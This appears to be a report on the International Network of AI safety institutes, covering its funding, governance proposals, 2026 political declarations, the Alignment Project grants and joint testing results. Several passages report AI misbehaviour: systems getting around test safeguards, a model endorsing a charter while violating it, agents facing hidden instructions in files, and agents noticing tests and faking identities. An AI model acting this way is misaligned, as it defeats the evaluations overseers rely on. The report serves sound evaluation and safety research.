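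Without a common budget, individual members have to pay for coordination. In 2024 the British and American institutes did most of this work, with help from other agencies such as the US State Department, and their governments paid for it. The members' budgets before the first meeting provide a rough test of whether the member with the most at stake does this work. CSIS, relying partly on private conversations with officials, put most of these budgets at around $10 million a year and the British institute's at about $65 million. Canada had pledged C$50 million (about US$36 million) over an unspecified period.

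On this measure the theory fits Britain, which had by far the largest budget and now coordinates the Network. It fits the first chair, the United States, less well, though two leaders are too few to settle the question. The American institute's budget seems to have been ordinary, although the government had asked Congress for an increase of $47.7 million for the institute and related work. The United States did have a large stake in another sense, because it had most of the companies whose models the institutes wanted to test.

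AISI has described Britain as coordinator "in 2026". With a few weeks of the year left, the members have not publicly named a successor or explained how they will choose one.

### The designs that the members could have chosen

In the weeks before the San Francisco meeting, three think tanks published advice on how to organise the Network.

Adan and her colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed three tiers of membership. Countries with an established institute would be core members, with a vote and access to everything the Network shared. Countries whose work was just beginning would be associate members, who could join working groups and use some of the shared resources but not vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could be observers on particular projects. Such a network could grow without giving every newcomer its most sensitive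 material, and China might take part as an associate. But governments may resent their rank. Kenya and Australia, which had no institutes, would presumably have started without a vote in a network they were helping to found.

They also wanted smaller working groups, because ten members with different interests might otherwise settle for the little they could all accept. Some groups would be permanent, and others would last for a single project so that any problems with an unfamiliar partner would end when the project did.

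They advised against arranging pre-deployment access for the Network as a whole. Companies had given the British and American institutes access partly because those governments could put pressure on them, and the Network had no such power. Wider access would also increase the risk of leaks, and companies might share less if they knew ten governments would see the results.

The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, was mainly concerned with who would run the Network from day to day. In *Safer together*, also from 2024, it compared three kinds of secretariat:

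- **A rotating secretariat**, as in the G7, shares the work and the influence among the members. But each new host may change the agenda, and knowledge gets lost at every handover.
- **A permanent secretariat in one country** can plan further ahead and keep experienced staff. Other members may suspect it of favouring its host.
- **A secretariat inside an international organisation** such as the OECD or the United Nations would have more legitimacy and could collect contributions in proportion to national income. It would probably also be slow, and might pay less attention to the most advanced models in order to balance the interests of many countries.

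Adan and her colleagues preferred to give the British and American institutes permanent posts and have other core members take turns filling one to three more. Members would contribute money voluntarily at first, and later perhaps by a formula based on national income.

CSIS recommended that the Network meet about every six months, start with a few projects it could finish, and then agree on common testing methods. It also recommended that members that contributed more have more say, and that new members first show they had enough expertise to contribute.

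| Proposal of 2024 | Who made it | What the members have done |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers of membership | Adan and colleagues | Not adopted. Companies and civil society groups attend some meetings without a formal status. |
| Working groups | Adan and colleagues | Adopted in part. Three members led the pilot test, and single institutes write papers on open questions. |
| Secretariat | Adan and colleagues, *Safer together* | None. One member coordinates. |
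| Joint funding of the Network | Adan and colleagues | No sign of it in the published statements. |
| A few projects first, then common testing methods | CSIS | Largely adopted. |
| Meetings about every six months | CSIS | Met or exceeded since December 2025, with three meetings held or planned in about seven months. |
| Influence in proportion to contribution | CSIS | No published rule, though the two leaders so far have been large contributors. |
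| Entry conditions for new members | CSIS | No published conditions, and no new members by July 2026. |

The members adopted the advice that took little money or time and did not require them to rank one another. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that they were following the think tanks, since governments short of both might have done the same without advice.

The present arrangement is closest to a rotating secretariat, although it has rotated only once. The Future Society's warning about shifting agendas seems apt, because the Network's leadership, name and focus all changed at about the same time. But the members might have wanted a narrower focus under any leader. The Network has had some continuity under British coordination, because members took up questions from the February list. The handover to the next coordinator will show how much of that continuity depends on Britain.

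### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In the autumn of 2026, national leaders began to ask for more than the Network was set up to do. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) in response to recent cases in which AI systems had got around the safeguards on tests and exploited security flaws. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the Call at its release, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

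A day later the number had risen to 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised what they wanted from three groups. AI companies should be required to test every frontier model before release and should give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get trustworthy evaluations. UN member states should consider a new international body to set standards, verify that states and companies comply, and call governments together when AI passes agreed capability thresholds.

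The Call creates no obligations, but the body it proposes would have powers that the Network lacks, particularly the power to verify. If governments founded that body, they would have to decide whether the Network should become its technical arm, continue separately or close.

The Network's members were divided. Australia, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission supported the Call. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan had not signed by 22 September, nor had China or India. A government that did not sign does not necessarily oppose international rules. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency.

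Some members were also planning to work in smaller groups. A few days before the Call, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen set out plans that included work on testing with Canada and the United Kingdom (Zorz, 2026, *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*). All three already belong to the Network, and they may find it easier to agree on something ambitious among themselves than to persuade the other seven members.

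According to one of its sponsors, the Call has had some influence at the United Nations. *UN Special Summit on AI Safety…* (Telecompaper, 2026) reports that after a special UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call. Her ministry's main message from the summit was the much more general one that AI should be human-centric and well governed.

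### The Paris Declaration

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published, is the political statement most directly relevant to the Network. Nine national leaders and the heads of nine companies signed it on 9 November. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

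The signatories recognised that the International Network could help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. The repository could hold test tools, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave).

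In February, the Network's experts had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, although a common format ought to be fairly easy to adopt. The leaders have now promised one without settling that question. They set no deadline, promised no money and did not choose anyone to run the repository. They also left each evaluator to judge which findings are sensitive, much as the Seoul Statement had left each government to judge what was appropriate to share.

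The companies promised to disclose the capabilities and known risks of their models and to maintain ways to shut the models down. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outside evaluators little access today could keep that promise without changing anything.

Only four of the Network's ten members signed: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Australia, the European Union, Kenya, the Republic of Korea, Singapore and the United States did not. The American absence matters most for the repository, because US CAISI tests many of the leading models and has not committed to publishing its findings there. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not sign either, although all four had sent leaders to the testing session at Bletchley three years earlier.

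Mostly different members of the Network signed the two statements of autumn 2026. Canada is the only member that had signed the Call by 22 September and then signed the Paris Declaration. The United States signed neither, although it had signed at Seoul and led the Network's founding. The members have so far agreed on how to measure AI while disagreeing about what governments should do with the measurements. The Network's new name emphasizes measurement, which may make it easier to keep those two questions separate.

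### Germany's decision to found an institute

Germany signed the Seoul Statement in 2024 but had no institute and did not become a separate member of the Network. On 8 June 2026 its National Security Council formally decided to found an institute to analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with international partners towards common standards, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). The subject had attracted wider attention in Germany during a debate about whether criminals could use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, to attack the financial system.

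*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) described "virtual beginnings" after the decision, with the institute's scope still unsettled. It discussed the institute's location, which Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were competing to provide. It also discussed the case for setting the institute up as a limited company, which affects how much it can pay its staff and how flexibly it can work.

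Germans also disagreed about the institute's purpose. The digital industry association Bitkom wanted it to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted it also to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in areas such as employment and health care. The narrower version would fit the Network's present work better. Wählisch was more concerned that even if the institute found a serious danger, its research might change nothing without a formal route to an authority that could act.

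Germany could become the first test of how the Network admits new members. The United States called the original ten the "initial" members, which suggests that they expected others to join. France and the European Union are already separate members, so Germany's EU membership should not be an obstacle. But the ten have not published conditions or a procedure for joining, and they might have to write some if Germany applies.

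### Promises that return

These documents are easiest to check by following one promise from text to text. The governments at Bletchley planned to develop best practices for testing, and the Network finished its first guide two years and eight months later. They raised the possibility of joint evaluations at Seoul, and by November 2024 three members had led the pilot test.

Other promises reappear in later documents, still as plans. In 2023 the eleven governments intended to explore staff exchanges. When the United Kingdom and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026, they again agreed only to explore them. The Seoul Statement mentioned monitoring AI incidents in 2024, and two and a half years later the signatories in Paris were still considering whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The Paris repository also looks much like the shared technical resources in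 the Seoul Statement.

When governments promise the same thing twice, they probably did not finish it the first time. The documents are less informative about how much work was done between the two promises, or about promises that later documents never mention again. Two institutes may have lent each other staff without announcing it, and institutes that exchange findings on dangerous capabilities have good reason not to publicize it.

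## What grant records show about pooled money

A grant usually leaves a record of who paid, who received the money and roughly how much, whereas governments can repeat a promise for years without keeping it. The International Network has no common fund, so the best records of shared funding come from programmes outside it. The largest of these programmes is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads.

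### Ways to share the bill

When several governments fund one research programme, they have to decide who chooses the projects and whose money pays for each. One option is a common pot, a joint fund that pays for the best projects regardless of country. According to ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds*, part of a guide for European research funders, each government has to accept a joint body's decisions, and a central unit pays out the money, some of it to researchers in other countries.

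Many governments are reluctant to fund researchers in other countries. In a virtual common pot, governments rank the proposals together, but each pays only its own researchers and monitors how they spend the money. This means no country can pay in more than its researchers get back.

Governments often demand such a return even when they share a fund, and the panel then has to choose projects partly by nationality. The demand makes some sense if a government mainly wants jobs and expertise at home, but less if it wants safer AI, because a published method for catching a deceptive model is just as useful to Canada if it was invented in Japan.

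Members can also contribute in kind, with equipment, staff time, computing or data. Members of ITER, the international fusion project, provide much of their support by building components for it. In AI research the obvious contribution is computing, which is easy to give across borders but hard to value. A cloud company may count its credits at list price, though they cost the company less to provide and are worth less to a researcher who already has computers.

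### A better project that a virtual common pot rejects

Suppose Britain, Canada and Japan each set aside £2 million for a joint call, and a panel ranks four proposals. Each proposal needs money for researchers in two or three of the countries.

| Rank | British share (£m) | Canadian share (£m) | Japanese share (£m) | Total (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
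| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In a virtual common pot, the top two projects use up Britain's £2 million. The third-ranked project then goes unfunded because Britain has no money left for its share, while the fourth goes ahead. Canada and Japan are each left with £0.5 million they cannot spend.

With a common pot, all four projects go ahead for exactly £6 million. Britain pays in £2 million and its researchers receive £2.5 million, with Canada and Japan each covering £0.25 million of the difference. Those two countries would be paying for a better set of projects, but their ministers would have to defend the transfer.

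A small shared reserve can solve the problem without a full common pot. If the European Union or a charity adds £0.5 million and the three governments divide it equally, Britain gets about £0.17 million and the third project still fails. If they use all of it to fill the British gap, the project survives. ERA-LEARN's *Distribution of EU financial contribution in cofunded calls* describes the same choice between a fixed return for each country and a longer list of funded projects. According to ERA-LEARN's *Mixed funding mode*, funders should first try to find more money at home, and should not insist on equal shares of such a top-up.

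Joint calls also involve paperwork that the example leaves out. According to *ERA-Nets and JPIs*, TU Dresden's guide to two kinds of European joint programme, a project normally needs at least three partners from three countries, and each partner must follow its own country's funding rules. German partners receive about €300,000 on average. For a team that wants to test an idea within a few months, finding two foreign partners and satisfying three sets of rules may not be worth it.

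### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds alignment research, which studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. The project started on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

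| Kind of backer | At the launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the Canadian institute | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Research organisations, charities and investors | CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |
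| Companies | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |

The list includes only three governments, all members of the Five Eyes. The announcements do not include how much each government paid, so they do not show whether the members with the most at stake paid most of the cost.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and made 60 awards, so at most 7.5 per cent of all applications succeeded, compared with 59 per cent of those shortlisted. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

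The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 projects are in eight countries. At least five of those countries therefore received grants although their governments were not among the backers. No funder that strictly required its contribution to return to its own country's researchers would have agreed to that. Applicants in at least 34 countries got nothing, so the money has spread much less widely than interest in the programme, though that could simply reflect the quality of the proposals.

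The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out the programme's two research goals: to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. Applicants could approach these goals from almost any discipline. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues use the economics of incentives and information to study questions such as what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

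The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set out a two-stage selection process. Applicants first sent a short proposal, with up to 500 words on the problem and their solution, which the institute judged on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. The schedule allowed a week between the deadline and the first results, which is very little time for 800 proposals. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to improve their plans with a "research sponsor" from the institute, before a separate panel assessed the full applications. The institute pays its grants monthly in arrears and requires a final report.

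Successful applicants could also get cloud computing. At the launch, AWS offered up to £5 million in credits for experiments larger than most universities can afford. Start-ups could receive venture capital in exchange for a stake in the company.

The backers mainly shared the call for proposals, the applications and much of the reviewing. The arrangement is not a common pot in the strict sense, because the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. It isn't a virtual common pot either, because applicants did not need their own government to take part. It saves a good deal of duplicated work, since an applicant can reach 16 organisations with one proposal, and it avoids arguments over a formula for dividing the cost.

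The weakness of pooled money is that somebody has to raise it again for each round. In February 2026 the British government said a second round would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later announced that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to run other academic grant programmes. Researchers who turned to alignment because of the first round cannot count on a second, and neither can universities that might want to hire them permanently.

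### National money for a shared research agenda

The Network's members tried a looser arrangement at their first meeting, in November 2024. They published a research agenda on synthetic content, and governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for work on it. They did not create a joint fund. According to the American fact sheet on the meeting, Australia would pay A$2.2 million a year through CSIRO, its national science agency, and the Republic of Korea would pay $1.8 million a year for four years through its own institute. The United States assigned $3.8 million through USAID, its foreign aid agency, for work on safe AI in partner countries, including research on synthetic content.

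These pledges are hard to add up because they cover different periods and the American one also had other purposes. Tracing them is even harder. The United States closed USAID in 2025, so the American money may never have reached the intended researchers, and by 2026 the Network's statements no longer mentioned synthetic content.

Some related money reached researchers through the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and charities support. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, lists 11 recipients of grants totaling more than $5 million. The fund's calls covered synthetic content, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the testing of AI agents, so the total does not measure its spending on synthetic content. For example, one grant went to the California Institute of Technology for detecting biological threats, and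 another went to Apollo Research for tools to monitor AI agents for scheming.

A shared agenda without a joint call is the easiest way to coordinate, since each government keeps its own money, rules and researchers. But nobody compares the projects before funding them, and an outsider cannot easily tell which ones exist because of the agenda. CSIRO, for example, might have studied synthetic content without it.

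Canada funds research in two ways. In the national programme it runs through CIFAR, it can support good ideas abroad and still choose the research questions alone. Through the Alignment Project, the Canadian institute and CIFAR give up some of that control but can choose from many more proposals. A small funder probably gains most from the second arrangement, because it could hardly attract and review 800 applications by itself.

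### Company money in a public programme

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which is a fifth of the fund and enough for about 12 average-sized projects. Microsoft's contribution is undisclosed, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition*. A company's money can go to a researcher in any country, so it can fill a gap like the one Britain's empty budget left in the example. It is also somewhat fair for AI companies to contribute, because they will be the main users of any method that works.

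The companies that fund this research have an interest in what it finds. A company might prefer problems it can solve to problems that suggest it should stop, and a researcher who hopes for another grant or a job may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the company. This can happen even if no company interferes in any decision.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the programme's organisers consider conflicts of interest from the first review of proposals onwards, and the research sponsors who help applicants do not sit on the final panel. OpenAI promises in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process. This is fairly credible for the first round, because OpenAI announced its grant after experts had reviewed the proposals, and the money allowed the programme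 to fund more of them. Anthropic and AWS, by contrast, were backers before applications opened.

The rules are weaker on conflicts of interest, because they do not explain what happens when a reviewer or adviser has one. Bengio sits on the programme's expert advisory board, and his organisation received a grant. Another adviser, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out. The advisers guide the programme's direction, and the published rules do not give them a vote on individual grants, so neither case is evidence of favouritism. It would still help to know who recused themselves and from which decisions.

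The institute decides case by case whether to restrict publication, depending on who pays, and advises applicants to check their funder's requirements before they release results. Projects with venture capital may face further limits on commercial information. Grantees own what they invent, but the programme gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. Requiring every funder to allow publication, except where the results would be dangerous, would better protect the public benefit.

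Companies can also gain influence by supplying the equipment. Capacity, a telecommunications trade publication, reported warnings about relying too much on international technology companies, and quoted the head of Civo, a British cloud provider. Civo has a commercial interest in such warnings because it competes with AWS and Microsoft. But researchers who build their experiments on one company's cloud may well find it expensive to leave when the free credits run out.

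### An early result

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), one of the first papers from the programme, is unfavourable to a method that some of the programme's backers have studied. The method is meant to teach a model good principles by training it on documents about them before the usual training on examples. Anthropic researchers had reported that this improved behaviour in situations the later examples did not cover, but OpenAI researchers had found that the effects tended to disappear after further training in reasoning.

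Baines and his colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents describing a charter that shares the work fairly, and then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. In tests where the fair and cheapest choices differed, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. They then repeated the training on examples, but changed 164 of them (2 per cent) so that the cheapest crew was chosen in violation of the charter. The rate fell to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

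The model also applied rules unevenly if the later examples did not demonstrate them. Training on the charter raised its success with two such rules from 19 to 53 per cent, and a smaller model's from 26 to 37 per cent. The setting is simple and artificial, and the researchers ran most of the experiments only once. They expect that AI companies have better versions of the method. Still, the result is a useful warning that a company could miss the change in behaviour if it checked only its model's statements about its principles.

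This single paper suggests that company money has not stopped unwelcome results from being published. It is weaker evidence about the value of pooling, because the Alignment Project shared the cost with Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and either could probably have paid for the work alone. The paper is only a few months old, so it is too early to know whether any developer has changed its training because of it.

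Most of the other projects are probably still running, since the default length was a year and the institute announced the awards in February 2026. The grant records show which ideas the funders chose, but a list of later papers would not show what the money achieved, because strong teams might have found funding elsewhere. The institute could better estimate how much difference the grants made if it followed the teams behind the 41 shortlisted proposals that did not win, as well as the 60 winners, and compared those whose scores were close to the cut-off. It would also have to find out who used the results, which the final reports might show if the institute published them.

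## What the joint tests found and who ran them

Members of the International Network have published the results of three joint testing exercises that they ran between October 2024 and July 2025. They mainly wanted to learn how to test models together, and they chose models and tests that suited that purpose. The lessons about method have lasted better than the scores, which describe a few models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

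| Exercise | Leaders | Models tested | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks |
| Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Singapore and Japan, with the United Kingdom leading a separate part on cybersecurity | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Five kinds of harm in ten languages |
| Agent exercise, July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Unnamed | Simulated tasks in nine languages, and practice problems in cybersecurity |

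### Three institutes test one model

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. Their experts met weekly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that they used old benchmarks that strong models had nearly mastered because they wanted to compare their own procedures.

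On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4 per cent in the American team's test, 94.8 in the British team's and 89.9 in Singapore's. The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their programs picked out the final number in different ways. If a limit cuts the model off before it reaches its answer, or the program picks out the wrong number, a correct solution counts as a mistake. Once the teams had fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, so about 60 per cent of the mistakes it had first counted were faults in the test.

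Singapore could have repeated its test many times without noticing, because the same fault would have lowered the score each time. This is the clearest case in the Network's record of a result that no member could have got alone. A gap of 1.6 points remained between the British and American scores, possibly because the British team had used different worked examples. (Measurement laboratories have a formula for deciding whether a gap like this matters.)

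The teams deliberately used different instructions for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text and a model loses marks for inventing one. The British team gave plain instructions and scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples and scored 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and scored 82.7.

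All of these scores are correct. The British figure is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one to the best the model could do. But anyone who compared the two without knowing that the instructions differed might conclude that the model had improved by nine points. The members responded by reporting a range of scores across different instructions. They also discussed registering their plans before a test and agreeing how to report negative results.

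Only the American team ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the team had given it worked examples only in English, so the test itself may have widened the gap. After discussing the results, the members concluded that they needed native speakers, and they included them in the next exercise.

### Ten languages and a judge model

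*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members tested whether a model's safeguards still work in languages other than English. The members tested in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, and covered five kinds of harm: violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy breaches, intellectual property violations, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions).

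The full set had 699 English prompts from three public datasets. The institutes translated these, partly by machine, to produce more than 6,000 prompts in other languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran both models in all ten languages on Moonshot, its own testing software. A third model labelled each answer. People at the institutes then labelled the answers in their own languages, and where they disagreed with the third model, the human label counted.

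The main measure was the acceptability rate, the percentage of answers that were relevant and did not help or encourage anyone to do harm. The rate averaged 85.1 per cent across the languages for one model and 73.7 per cent for the other. The report does not identify which model got which score. Answers in other languages were usually slightly less safe than those in English, by at most 10 to 15 per cent.

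Individual scores differed more than the averages did. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

Sometimes an answer was safe only because the model had failed to understand the question. One French prompt contained a question in a simple cipher, and the model was supposed to refuse to decode it. The model agreed but decoded it incorrectly, and the answer counted as acceptable. A more capable model that was equally willing to decode the question would have failed the test.

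### How often the judge model was wrong

The discrepancy rate is the percentage of answers on which the judge model and the human annotators disagreed. It was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, followed by Telugu at 15.0 and Mandarin at 10.6. Six of the ten languages had a rate above 5 per cent.

The judge model and human annotators disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named person could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The judge model accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. The judge model also tended to miss refusals that didn't come first, and in Farsi a refusal often follows an explanation out of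 politeness.

A low discrepancy rate can mislead when harmful answers are rare. Japan's annotators checked 400 answers from each model on one of the datasets. They found 30 of one model's answers unacceptable, of which the judge model caught 11 and missed 19. The judge never rejected an answer that the humans had accepted, so it disagreed with them on fewer than 5 per cent of the answers. But a judge that approved everything would have disagreed on only 7.5 per cent. With the other model, the judge caught 41 of 81 unacceptable answers. It is therefore better to report the share of harmful answers a judge model misses alongside its overall discrepancy rate.

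The human labels are an imperfect standard, though. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi had one. Annotators could see the judge model's verdict while they worked, which may have drawn them towards it and made the discrepancy rates too low. They also seem to have understood the instructions differently. The Canadian institute's Cantonese annotator accepted an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because it carried a warning and the guidelines appeared to allow that. Another annotator had rejected an answer with much the same pattern in the DNA case.

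Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the differences between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, which suggests that annotators' habits were not the main cause. But their results come from one run per language, so small differences should carry little weight.

### When the law changes the right answer

The Canadian institute found that one prompt about intellectual property no longer tested what its designers had intended, a problem that better translation could not solve. The institute had translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese, but it judged the answers for Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada, under Canadian law. The prompt involved *The Waste Land* by T. S. Eliot, who died in 1965. The poem's Canadian copyright expired on 1 January 2016, 50 years after his death. In the United Kingdom and the European Union, where copyright generally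 lasts 70 years after an author's death, the poem is protected until the end of 2035.

A model that refused to reproduce the whole poem would be complying with UK law but would be needlessly unhelpful in Canada, so two institutes could score the same answer differently without either making a mistake. In the pilot, the teams could trace a disagreement to a fault and fix it. For this kind of disagreement, they would have to name a country in the prompt, score the answer separately under each country's law, or leave the question out. The Canadian institute advised members to consider regional law and culture when choosing prompts for later exercises.

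Another weakness of its Cantonese results was that the models rarely answered in Cantonese. One model replied entirely in English to half the prompts and in Mandarin to another 42 per cent. A Cantonese speaker would have received the same answers, but they provide little evidence of how safely the models write Cantonese.

### Agents that handle money and private data

In the third exercise, the members tested AI agents. They published the results to accompany a July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercise had two strands with separate leaders, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both.

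Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking, so that an agent's mistakes would hurt nobody. There were three kinds of task:

- **The user asks for something harmful**, such as a fake passport. A safe agent refuses.
- **The user asks for something harmless, but the agent meets a trap along the way.** A file might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. A safe agent ignores the instruction and finishes the job.
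- **The user asks for something harmless that is easy to do unsafely.** A file of posts to publish might include a password. A safe agent leaves it out or asks the user first.

Two models served as agents. The larger one passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, from about 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 23 per cent. These rates were lower than in any part of the multilingual exercise, but the models, the tasks and the definition of failure were different. An agent failed a harmless task if it leaked data or could not work the tools. In English, the agents could not work the tools in about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore counted both unsafe behaviour and incompetence as failures, and the French institute advised the members to look at the three kinds of task separately.

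The smaller model's pass rate on the sensitive-information tasks was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute examined the transcripts and concluded that the model was worse at following the hidden instructions and using the tools in Farsi, rather than more cautious. It often left a harmful task half done. The institute expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. If so, a government that tested a model only once, while it was still weak in the national language, could be falsely reassured.

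Differences between languages were often too small to trust. The larger model passed 57 per cent of the tasks in English and 47 per cent in Farsi, but with 156 tasks and a single run in each language, a gap of ten points could be due to chance. Translation mistakes were another problem, because the institutes had to translate software as well as text. If they translated a name in a task but not in the tool that looked it up, the agent failed because of the mismatch.

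Some agents also noticed that the setting was artificial. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while describing the task as an exercise and warning the user to use such simulations responsibly. The annotators found at least seven such cases in English. An agent that knows it is in a test may act differently elsewhere, so the members recommended more realistic tools.

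### Judges of agents, and two national experiments

This time two judge models also scored the agents, and the institutes kept the models' verdicts on a separate sheet from the annotators'. On average, one model disagreed with the annotators on about 23 per cent of the tasks and the other on about 28 per cent, with disagreement as high as 41 per cent in one language. These averages are only moderately better than those of a judge that failed every task, which would have disagreed on roughly 35 per cent because the agents passed about that share overall.

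The two judge models made basic mistakes. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judge models classified the request as harmless. In another, one judge model wrote that the agent had started on a harmful task but still labelled the response an outright refusal. Both models were too lenient in most languages, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators.

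The French institute thought part of the problem was the instructions, which required the judge model to work out what kind of task it was looking at, although the evaluators already knew. The institute wrote a version that dropped this step and instead had the judge model check whether the agent's tools had worked. It tried the new version on a model it ran itself, but only as a demonstration, so it is not clear how much the change improved the scoring.

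The Korean institute varied the agents. It ran one model at eleven temperature settings, which control how random its output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also compared larger and smaller versions of other models. The larger versions were generally safer, but one did worse on fraud than its smaller version. The institute couldn't explain this, but suspected that the judge models might have mislabelled some results.

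### What the settings did in the cybersecurity tests

The British institute led the cybersecurity strand. Together with the EU AI Office and the Australian team, it ran two openly available models, labelled E and F, on two public sets of practice problems, one with 40 difficult problems and the other with 79 easier ones. The teams ran each model on each problem ten times, then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score.

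Most of the changes the teams tested had little effect. More elaborate instructions did not help the models. When the teams took away one of the agents' software tools, the agents usually found a way around the gap but used far more computing. The choice of problems mattered most. With the standard settings, Model E solved about 68 per cent of the easier set but only about 10 per cent of the harder one.

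The teams doubled the amount of text that Model E could read and write, but the agent solved almost no more problems. The original limit had seemed too low because the agent reached it in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at the harder problems. But the agent had not been making progress, and in more than half of all its attempts it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. Evaluators should therefore raise the limit and see whether the score changes before they conclude that the limit caused the failures. A more capable agent might well benefit from a higher limit.

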